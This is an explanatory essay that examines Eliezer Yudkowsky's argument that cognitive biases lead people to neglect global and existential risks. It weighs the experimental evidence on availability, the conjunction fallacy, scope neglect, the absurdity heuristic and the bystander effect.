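# Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that cognitive biases lead people to neglect global risks

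## What the 2008 chapter argues, and which way its biases push

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), he argued that well-documented errors of human judgement may lead people to underrate dangers to humanity as a whole. In a 2017 essay on AI alone, he argued that people hold back from acting on the risk because they fear looking foolish.

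The chapter draws on the heuristics and biases programme, a line of research in cognitive psychology that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded in the early 1970s. A heuristic is a quick mental rule that usually gives a good enough answer. A bias is a systematic error, often one that a heuristic produces in predictable conditions. Yudkowsky examines how such errors affect people's thinking about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. AI is only one of his examples, alongside asteroids, engineered viruses, nanotechnological war and physics accidents, and he wrote a separate chapter on it for the same book. In *Two draft papers*, the message that announced the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) recommended it to anyone new to the experimental results on human error.

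Critics often attribute warnings of catastrophe to the psychology of the people who give them. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novel in which an asteroid strike destroys modern civilisation. A reader might call the book dystopian and apocalyptic, and attribute it to the author's naive inability to deal with a complex technological society. That may be fair criticism of a novel, but it has no bearing on how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which we can learn only from astronomy and the historical record. Yudkowsky found a milder case in writing about AI. Joel Garreau, in *Radical Evolution* (2005), seemed to him to treat a slow rise in a mind's capability as a more mature and sophisticated scenario than a very fast one, even though the speed is a technical question that can't be settled by taste.

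### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky does not number his premises, but the argument comes down to three of them and a conclusion:

1. Experiments show that people make certain errors of judgement systematically.
2. People make the same errors when they judge risks to all of humanity.
3. The net effect of the errors is too little concern about those risks.
4. So the present neglect of such risks is, at least in part, a mistake.

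If all of this is right, it would explain why people neglect global risks, but it would not show that any particular risk is large. A homeowner who has never seen a meteorite may underestimate the chance of one coming through the roof and still be right not to insure against it.

Decades of experiments support the first premise. Yudkowsky admits that the second is an extrapolation, since nobody had run experiments specifically on the psychology of existential risk when he wrote. His main reason for it is that higher stakes do not eliminate the errors. Experimenters have offered subjects money for correct answers, as much as three months' salary in one study in China, and the biases have generally persisted. He argues that subjects err because they do not know how to do better, and that telling them the survival of humankind depended on their answer would not teach them. This is reasonable,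 though it supports the claim that the errors persist better than any claim about their size in this setting.

The third premise carries most of the weight, and it needs checking one bias at a time.

### Availability and hindsight

People judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Most people wrongly think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

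With causes of death, the heuristic often produces too much concern. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people greatly overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Their subjects thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which killed about 16 times as many, and thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. A follow-up study found that these errors correlated with coverage in two newspapers, at .85 and .89. These findings could support an argument that the public worries too much about dramatic dangers.

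Yudkowsky's argument relies on people underestimating risks when they have no examples to recall. People on flood plains refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Robert Kates, who studied them in 1962, called them "very much prisoners of their experience". They didn't think it worth preparing for losses greater than those from the worst flood they could remember. Later work found that when dams and levees stopped the regular small floods, people felt safe and took fewer precautions. The rare large flood then did so much more damage that the average yearly loss went up. Extinction is the extreme case, since no one can remember one. The nearest candidate, the Toba eruption of about 73,000 BCE, may have left only a few thousand humans alive, but it happened long before writing existed.

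Tversky and Kahneman note in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, as well as by how easily they remember examples. A vivid list of everything that could go wrong can make an expedition seem far more dangerous than it is, while people may leave out dangers that are hard to conceive of. So an unprecedented catastrophe can still come to mind easily if enough people describe it well. Availability most clearly predicts neglect of dangers that are both unprecedented and hard to picture.

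Yudkowsky argues that hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, also leads people to neglect global risks, though less directly. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people to judge whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood at a drawbridge. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to justify precautions. Of those who learned that the flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent, and an explicit instruction to avoid hindsight barely changed that figure. Yudkowsky infers that people who find the past predictable will expect the future to be predictable too, and will guard against the last disaster (box-cutters on aeroplanes, after the attacks of September 2001) instead of preparing for surprises in general. The inference is plausible, but the drawbridge experiment measured a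 different effect, in which people demand too much precaution after the fact.

### Detailed stories and the arithmetic of risk

Adding a condition to a claim can never make it more probable. People break this rule when the extra detail makes a story more convincing, which is called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, subjects read about Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student with a concern for social justice, and then ranked statements about her by probability. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

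Professional forecasters make this mistake too. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, about events in the coming year. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%, more than three times as high, though the two events together must be less likely than the break alone.

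Detail therefore makes a story seem more probable than it is, whether the story is alarming or reassuring, and Yudkowsky gives examples of both. People might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, though the second covers more cases. Someone else may say that nanotechnological war is no worry because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, prevent its spread, build a shield against every possible attack and keep all this going indefinitely. Each added clause makes this plan sound better thought out, although it is also one more thing that has to go right.

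Suppose a reassurance depends on seven independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all seven hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If there are instead seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Both figures come from the same calculation, because a condition with a 90% chance of holding has a 10% chance of failing.

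People tend to overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most subjects preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). They also preferred the 50% bet to betting on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the figure for a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little.

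Yudkowsky points out that human extinction in the next century has the form of the third bet. It could come from any of the causes in the book, or from one that nobody foresaw, so people are likely to underrate its probability. This is one of his better arguments for the third premise, but the effect it describes is limited. The chance that at least one of seven things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. If seven dangers each have a one in a thousand chance, their combined chance is about 0.7%, so a person who used the figure for only one of them would underestimate the total by a factor of at most seven. A prediction of disaster that needs seven developments to occur in sequence is also a chain, like any reassurance, so people will overrate it too.

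### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore wrote often for SL4, one of the mailing lists to which Yudkowsky had sent the draft. He denied that the Linda experiment showed anyone making an error (*Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, 2006). He argued that listeners fill in what a speaker leaves out. When the options are "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", a sensible listener takes the first to mean a bank teller who is *not* active in the movement. On that reading, choosing the second breaks no rule of probability.

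In a version of the draft dated five days after Loosemore's post, Yudkowsky (2006) raises this reading and answers it with a different experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. The published chapter keeps the answer. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and the player picks a sequence and wins $25 if it turns up in 20 rolls. Two of the options are RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with a G in front, so any series of rolls that contains the second also contains the first, and nobody can gain by picking the second. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money picked it, apparently because the extra green makes it look more like the die. The choice doesn't involve a description of a person, or the words "and" or "probable", which students could misunderstand.

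Tversky and Kahneman, who ran the original study, had also tested for this misreading directly. When they had people rate each statement about Linda on a scale, which removes the reason to read one as excluding the other, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they changed the plain statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure fell to 57%. In a similar test, practising physicians ranked an unlikely symptom as less probable than the same symptom paired with a typical one 91% of the time. Asked afterwards, 60 of 62 physicians said they had not assumed that the single symptom was the patient's only one. Wording explains some of the Linda result, but a large error remains even when the wording discourages the misreading.

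Loosemore also made a second point, which the die experiment does not address. One group of students put the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%. Another group put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. Neither group saw the other's question, so the students could not have read extra meaning into one by comparing it with the other. Loosemore suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes, while the second assumed that the earthquake would cause a flood and judged only how likely a deadly earthquake was. He added that this would need testing. Tversky and Kahneman give a similar explanation, in which the scenario reminds people of a cause and they tend to judge how likely the effect is given that cause, instead of how likely both are together. They and Loosemore disagree mainly about whether to call this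 irrational. That disagreement hardly matters for Yudkowsky's argument, because on either account people give the more detailed forecast a higher probability.

Loosemore does limit the argument's use against actual forecasts. A futurist who lists five trends may be offering five partly separate reasons for one conclusion, in which case it is a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if all five had to hold. The same goes for reassurances. Yudkowsky's example works because he stipulates that the failure of any one condition could be fatal. If the five conditions were instead safeguards, and any one of them were enough to prevent disaster, a longer list would be a good reason to feel safer.

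### Films and feelings

Numbers that people know are irrelevant still affect their estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Yudkowsky asks how much stronger the effect of a whole film must be. Journalists writing about AI bring up the *Terminator* films and, though they know the story is invented, treat it as something that happened once and might happen again. He calls this generalising from fictional evidence.

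He cites no experiment in which a film changed anyone's estimate of a global risk, so this is a conjecture, and the direction of any effect is unclear. *Terminator* presumably frightens some people, but Yudkowsky lists among his reasons for neglect that in films the world is saved in the end. His complaint about the content of people's thinking is more persuasive. If the scenarios and options in a discussion all come from films, the discussion can go wrong whether the participants are alarmed or calm.

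The evidence is better for the affect heuristic, in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by their general liking or dislike of it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) gave 213 students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, each covering only risks or only benefits. Among students who read that nuclear power was safe, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text didn't mention benefits. In a separate experiment, the tendency to see risky things as useless and useful things as safe was stronger when people had only about five seconds per answer.

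The effect appeared in ten of the twelve cases, not "in each case" as Yudkowsky writes. Both exceptions came from texts that played down a technology's benefits, which should have made it seem riskier but did not. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and found the same asymmetry. Praise for a technology's benefits lowered its perceived risk by about 0.6 of a point, while reading that the benefits were small did not raise it. If anything, this asymmetry suits Yudkowsky's argument, since information about benefits makes people less wary but not more. Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither study shows feeling to be the cause. Less emotional reasoning could produce the same pattern.

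Yudkowsky uses himself as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected AI to bring the largest benefits and felt no anxiety about it. After years of closer work he still expected the benefits, but the most powerful technologies now seemed to him the hardest to make safe. Enthusiasm for AI can lead someone to make the error he describes, while dislike of AI companies can lead to the opposite error.

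### Do the biases cut both ways?

A sceptic can easily use the same biases to argue that people worry too much about AI. The worry could come from frightening films, elaborate scenarios that sound likelier than they are, heavy press coverage or plain dislike of the technology. Yudkowsky never works out the net effect of the biases. Late in the chapter he lists possible reasons why more people do not act on existential risks, and for each bias he gives only the effect that leads to neglect. The list is a reasonable answer to why people do nothing, but it is weak evidence that the biases cause more neglect than excessive worry.

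Some of the biases push people toward neglecting the risks Yudkowsky has in mind. No one remembers a human extinction, so people who judge risks by what they can recall will tend to underestimate it. Scope neglect, the habit of valuing a harm almost without regard to its size, distorts judgment most when the harm is largest. The experiments in which people in groups ignored smoke filling a room also point to inaction. Detailed stories, films and feelings can push either way, depending on who is telling the story and whether the listener likes the technology. Overconfident forecasts can be too high or too low. The third premise therefore has to be argued separately for each danger, and it was probably stronger for AI in 2008, when few people outside a small circle had heard any warning, than it is for a danger that is constantly in the news.

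### Yudkowsky's warnings about using the argument

Bias can be used to explain either worry or calm about global risks, and Yudkowsky spends a good part of the chapter on the hazards of such explanations. His main concern is disconfirmation bias, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. As the psychologist Thomas Gilovich put it, people ask whether the evidence compels them to believe a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to believe one they like.

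Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2000) had students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and put more effort into attacking opposing ones. After reading a balanced set, they held their original views more firmly. These effects were stronger in students who knew the most about politics, because they had more knowledge to use against opposing arguments. Yudkowsky warns that readers who learn about biases but look for them only in opponents' arguments will respond to evidence more slowly than before, and that the chapter will have harmed them.

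The habit can distort views of global risk in either direction. Extinction is an unpleasant prospect, so people may look for arguments that it will not happen. Someone who has staked a reputation on a danger has a motive to look for flaws in reassurances. Yudkowsky also warned that if merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, no scientist would ever suggest one again. He said he did not know how to solve this institutional problem.

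In a section headed "A final caution", Yudkowsky says a critic should first show that an opponent has the facts wrong in a way that matters to the conclusion. If the critic can find no such mistake, the opponent's psychology is irrelevant. Any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble at least one known bias, so the resemblance proves very little. He thinks accusations of the conjunction fallacy are harder to abuse than psychoanalysis, because the accuser naturally goes on to list the details that make a story improbable, and others can then check them. The rule about checking facts first applies equally to people who warn of disaster and people who dismiss the warnings. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe very low may be relying on what is easy to remember, but a critic still has to find the mistake in the estimate before explaining what caused it.

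## Scope neglect and the sense that an idea is absurd

How much people worry about a danger depends on how likely and how bad they think it would be. Most of the biases described so far distort estimates of likelihood, while scope neglect, or insensitivity to size, distorts people's sense of how bad the danger would be.

### Birds and drinking water

The main example in Yudkowsky's chapter is a 1993 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues. The researchers told people that migrating birds drown each year in uncovered oil ponds they mistake for water. They then asked how large a tax increase people would accept to pay for nets over the ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

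Risks to human life produce a similar pattern. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell (1995) asked people what they would pay to reduce a risk of death from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk was about 600 times higher, the average amount rose only from $3.78 to $15.23.

Elasticity measures how closely payment follows size:

elasticity = ln(payment ratio) / ln(size ratio)

Dividing the logarithm of the ratio of payments by the logarithm of the ratio of sizes gives 1 if payment is proportional to size and 0 if it does not depend on size. For the birds, ln(88/80) / ln(100) is about 0.02, so a harm ten times as large raises the payment by about 5%. For the water, ln(15.23/3.78) / ln(600) is about 0.22, so the same increase in harm raises the payment by about two-thirds.

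According to Yudkowsky, the most widely accepted explanation is what Kahneman and colleagues (1999) call valuation by prototype. People picture one typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and their feeling about that image largely determines how much they offer to pay. This is an instance of the affect heuristic. The image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. A bigger number increases the feeling only a little, rather than in proportion to the number, which would account for the modest rise in the water study.

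Kahneman and Jack Knetsch (1992) suggested a rival explanation, that people pay for moral satisfaction. They give enough to feel that they have done their part, and that amount depends on the person, not on the birds. Glenn Harrison (1992) suggested another, that people have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and give it as their answer to any environmental question. On all three accounts, raising a prospective death toll from 10 million to 100 million would not make people ten times as determined to prevent it.

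### Do people really ignore size?

In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), Carson, an economist who designs surveys of this kind, says he thinks the bird survey was a poor one. People filled in the forms themselves in Atlanta shopping malls, and many of them were young. The forms also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so a respondent who went by the percentages saw three small quantities. Exxon sponsored the research when oil companies were disputing this way of valuing environmental damage. Carson still counts the result as evidence of insensitivity, and the median answer was $25 in all three groups.

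David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who talked through their reasoning aloud. The average answers were $84, $62 and $122. Carson found that two very large answers had distorted these averages, and that without those two the averages rose steadily, from $54 to $62 to $88. People did respond to size, but with an elasticity of only about 0.11.

Carson argues more broadly that most surveys do detect scope. He lists more than 30 in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and offered significantly more for the larger amount. One is a drinking-water study by Mitchell and Carson, who also supplied Yudkowsky's water figures. Carson's question is whether people pay more for a larger amount, while Yudkowsky's argument concerns how much more they pay. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*,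 objected to the scope tests on the grounds that a statistically significant difference may still be too small. They found only three studies in which anyone could judge whether the response was large enough.

Recent work has not settled the matter. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, re-analysed 120 data sets from surveys that ask people to say yes or no to a single price. The data allowed 52 comparisons between groups, nine of them tests of scope. The share of the 52 comparisons that showed a significant difference ranged from 35% to 73% across five statistical methods, so whether a survey is said to "detect scope" can depend on the method used. One common method found a significant difference in four of the nine scope tests. Whitehead and colleagues warn against judging such surveys in general by these results.

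*Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) found that people's offers for conserving the Amazon rainforest responded to scope when they had seen a high-quality video, and that virtual reality worked no better. This supports Carson's view that clear descriptions reduce scope neglect, although a larger area of forest is easier to show on film than a larger number of future people.

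Some flattening is also rational. Someone who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 to save 200,000 at the same rate, and few households could afford that. People may also doubt that a very large programme would work. In a survey on Kentucky horse farms, respondents valued preserving all the farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because they found complete preservation implausible. But a tight budget can't explain why a hundredfold increase in birds added only $8. Budget limits also don't apply when people are asked what governments should put first, since the answer costs them nothing.

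### How bad people think extinction would be

Yudkowsky had no experiments on existential risk to draw on, so he offered his own observation, which he called anecdotal, that the prospect of extinction seems to trigger "a different mode of thinking". People who would never dream of hurting a child hear of such a risk and say that maybe the human species doesn't deserve to survive. The same people would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris, yet they calmly discuss the end of humanity, which would include the deaths of everyone they love. He argued that this happens because people evaluate descriptions of events instead of the events themselves, and "end of the world" is a phrase from myths and films.

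*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports later experiments of this kind. The researchers first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people think extinction is *uniquely* bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second means judging that the loss of humanity's future matters more than the deaths of most people now alive.

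Other groups answered altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
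| Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Every result below the first row differed significantly from it, except the American result for sterilisation. Of the 28 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt.

The majority answer is not the kind of scope neglect found in the bird survey. Someone who correctly counted only the immediate deaths would also call the first difference greater, because 80% of humanity is four times as many people as the remaining 20%. Most participants left out the future. Some had apparently overlooked it, since a reminder changed many answers. But most of the Americans kept their view even after the reminder, which may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Some of the disagreement is probably moral. Parfit thought the loss of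 future generations made extinction far worse, while on some ethical theories extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes.

These results fit poorly with Yudkowsky's remark that in the different mode of thinking, human deaths are "suddenly no longer bad". Schubert and colleagues concluded that people feel so strongly for the victims that they neglect the long-term consequences. Only a minority of people hold the attitude Yudkowsky described. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which between 7% and 9% of people said extinction within the next century would be good, and another 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. A direct test of Yudkowsky's explanation would compare reactions to the phrase "human extinction" with reactions to a description of the particular people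 and places that would be lost.

### Extinction as a public priority

Coleman and colleagues also asked people how likely extinction is this century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. They cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate was 6%, so the public's estimates were not low by comparison. This seems to conflict with the idea that people neglect extinction because they can't recall any examples and so think it improbable. However, the figures may be unreliable, since many people struggle with percentages, and in an earlier study only 3.1% of participants thought humans would go extinct within the next 100 years.

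When asked about extinction risk on its own, 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. When a separate sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. In the first sample, 92% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly.

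The researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. With about eight billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 2.4 billion lives, about 40 times the death toll of the Second World War. Someone who meant the 30% literally and ranked dangers by expected deaths would put something else ahead of any smaller expected loss. This looks like scope neglect applied to extinction itself, and respondents were not being asked to spend their own money.

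People do not seem to hold such thresholds firmly, though. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely a risk to a city of one million people would have to be for it to be the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. But the two groups gave similar answers when they divided resources between extinction risks and five current issues. Their averages were 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3, where higher numbers mean a stronger preference for preventing extinction.

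In another experiment, researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to calculate expected value by multiplying how likely an outcome is by how much it matters. Most learned it well enough to solve practice problems. The training did not change participants' priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

If people ranked extinction low only because they had not grasped its scale, the question about the city should have raised its ranking. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, and acknowledge that they did not closely examine how much more people care about those suffering now. Scope neglect is still a plausible part of the explanation, but correcting it for a few minutes in a survey is not enough to change what people want governments to do.

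### The absurdity heuristic

People may accept a 5% chance of extinction in general and still dismiss a particular way it could happen because it sounds ridiculous. Yudkowsky calls this the absurdity heuristic, in which people judge a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar. The term comes from his 2007 blog post *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* and appears in neither the 2008 chapter nor the 2017 essay. The post reports no experiments. He suspected that people are especially sensitive to absurdity when it might mean someone is cheating them, and he noticed that they seem to object unusually strongly to predictions about technology.

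The heuristic usually works, because most things that sound absurd are false. Yudkowsky describes three situations in which it misleads:

- **People know the underlying laws.** A helium balloon rises, although objects normally fall, and anyone who can do the calculation should trust it over the impression. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced an accusation of fraud for selling shares on the "absurd" promise of sending the human voice across the Atlantic.
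- **Abstract evidence points the other way.** Yudkowsky's example is research that he took to show no net health benefit from extra spending on medicine, which people reject because medicine obviously cures.
- **Familiar patterns do not last.** Over fifty years the look of everyday life changes so much that the future usually seems absurd in advance.

He did not conclude that anything can happen. As far as anyone knew, he wrote, no event of the 20th century had broken the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. (A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, which did not count mass as energy.)

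Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries the heuristic has predicted worse than "maximum entropy", which means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, as someone who knew nothing would. He wrote that people would have done better to say "I don't know".

A commenter objected that this relies on a selected sample, because we remember the absurd ideas that came true and forget the far larger number that did not. Another replied that the penalty for being wrong is what matters. If people give each idea they call absurd a 1% chance, and one in ten of those ideas comes true, the one miss lowers their accuracy more than the nine correct dismissals raise it.

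The arithmetic partly supports both of them. One way to score a forecaster is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Take ten absurd-sounding predictions, of which one comes true:

- At 1% each, the score is 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.009.
- At 10% each, it is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039.
- At 50% each, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

The reply is right that the person who dismissed everything did four times worse than someone with the right odds, but that person also did nine times better than someone who treated every prediction as a coin toss. Giving absurd-sounding predictions a 1% chance scores worse than giving them 50% only if more than about 15% of them come true, and nobody in the discussion had measured how many do. Yudkowsky's claim is safest against people who rule absurd ideas out completely, since a forecaster who gives such predictions a 0% chance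 ends up with a score of zero if even one comes true. The first commenter later agreed that seeming absurd can never justify so strong a claim about the distant future, but maintained that it is still some evidence.

Nobody can avoid the absurdity heuristic altogether. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander (2022) answered a reader who had criticised him for mocking Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously and knows that many find it absurd, asked what a better argument against Neom would look like. He could calculate that the project would cost ten times its budget, but that assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could look into their building costs, but that assumes they have no secret construction technology. Every argument ends in a premise that people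 accept because denying it seems absurd, so the practical problem is knowing when to stop questioning premises.

Alexander argues that Yudkowsky's three cases don't help much with that, because they apply once someone has supplied the contrary facts. Alexander's own advice, which he calls mediocre, is to keep a record of predictions. If things you give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing ideas too quickly. He also recommends thinking again when someone you trust presents evidence, and occasionally checking a belief that seems certain.

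Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why an idea came up. A random guess at a number between one and a million needs no investigation, but Neom deserves some because a government planned to spend $500 billion on it. Anyone who dismisses the plan should be able to explain why the government made it. Alexander thinks it did so because the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him. By the same test, someone who finds a warning of extinction absurd should be able to explain why serious people give it. Alexander admits that this approach is very close to explaining away an opponent's beliefs by their psychology, which he hates and thinks always fails.

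## Why people in groups stay calm, and what a fire alarm does

The biases above distort what people believe about a danger, but people can also suspect that something is wrong and do nothing because nobody around them is acting. Yudkowsky includes this as one bias among many in his 2008 chapter and makes it the basis of his argument in his 2017 essay on AI. He starts that argument with a psychology experiment involving smoke.

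### The smoke experiment

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, let smoke into a room through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups (38%). When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one student in ten reported it.

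The fall from 75% to 38% is bigger than it looks, because a group of three has three chances to produce a report. If each member had acted as people do when alone, all three would have stayed silent only about 1.6% of the time (0.25³), and 98% of groups would have reported the smoke. A rate of 38% is what we would expect if each person in a group had only about a 14.5% chance of acting. Only one of the 24 people in groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

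The samples were small. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 76% for the three of eight groups that reported, and about 53% to 90% for the 18 of 24 people who did. But even if each person had only a 53% chance of acting, about 90% of groups of three would produce a report, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Two reasons for doing nothing

People are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. In a 2009 blog post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky gives the two standard explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves it to the others to act and to take the blame if no one does. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person hides their concern and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

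Yudkowsky doubted that diffusion of responsibility was the main cause, partly because a fire would have threatened the students themselves. This is a fair point but not conclusive, since a single report would have protected all three people in the room. Each still had some reason to leave the reporting to someone else.

An earlier experiment removed almost all pluralistic ignorance by preventing participants from seeing how others reacted. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, where they heard what seemed to be another student having an epileptic seizure. The voice was a recording. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who believed they were the only listener reported it, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

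So each person in a group was much less likely to help, but a real victim would hardly have been worse off. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as for one person alone.

In *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, Stalder (2008) found a similar pattern when he re-examined a 1981 review of more than 50 studies. When bystanders knew about each other but couldn't see each other, victims got help from groups 89% of the time and from lone bystanders 82% of the time. When bystanders could see or talk to each other, victims were less likely to get help from a group than from a lone bystander. In the studies with real groups, about 61% of lone bystanders helped, while someone helped in about half of the pairs and threes.

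Stalder suggests that diffusion of responsibility may not be strong enough by itself to leave a victim without help. He also warns that the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, and the 89% is an estimate, since each "group" contained only one real subject. Still, the comparison supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it suggests that more of the failure to help comes from the calm that people see in each other.

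### How the bystander effect has held up

Later research supports the basic finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* reports that people alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of the 56 comparisons in the 1981 review. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. This effect is much smaller than the smoke experiment suggests.

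Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, which The Psychologist reported, people saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues argue that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, so other people's calm is less likely to mislead them.

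Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied CCTV recordings of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten cases, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). This is good evidence against the popular belief that crowds stand by and watch, but weaker evidence against the bystander effect, which concerns each person's chance of acting. If fifteen bystanders each had only the 14.5% chance implied by the smoke experiment, and acted independently, at least one would help about 90% of the time.

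Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he had read a number of replications and variations of the smoke research and that the effect was "blatant", though he added that nobody could be sure any result in psychology would survive further testing. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a woman who was alone got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed put. The film mostly repeats the condition with actors, so it gives little support to the result for groups of three real subjects, which matters most for society at large.

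The later research limits Yudkowsky's analogy but does not refute it. Other people's inaction matters most when it is unclear whether anything is wrong. A man beating someone in the street is clearly an emergency. Smoke from a vent is less clear, and a prediction about future AI is less clear still.

### Evidence or permission

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He was responding to people who thought it was too early to work on AGI safety and proposed waiting until AGI was clearly near. He used fire alarms to argue that they misunderstood why they were waiting.

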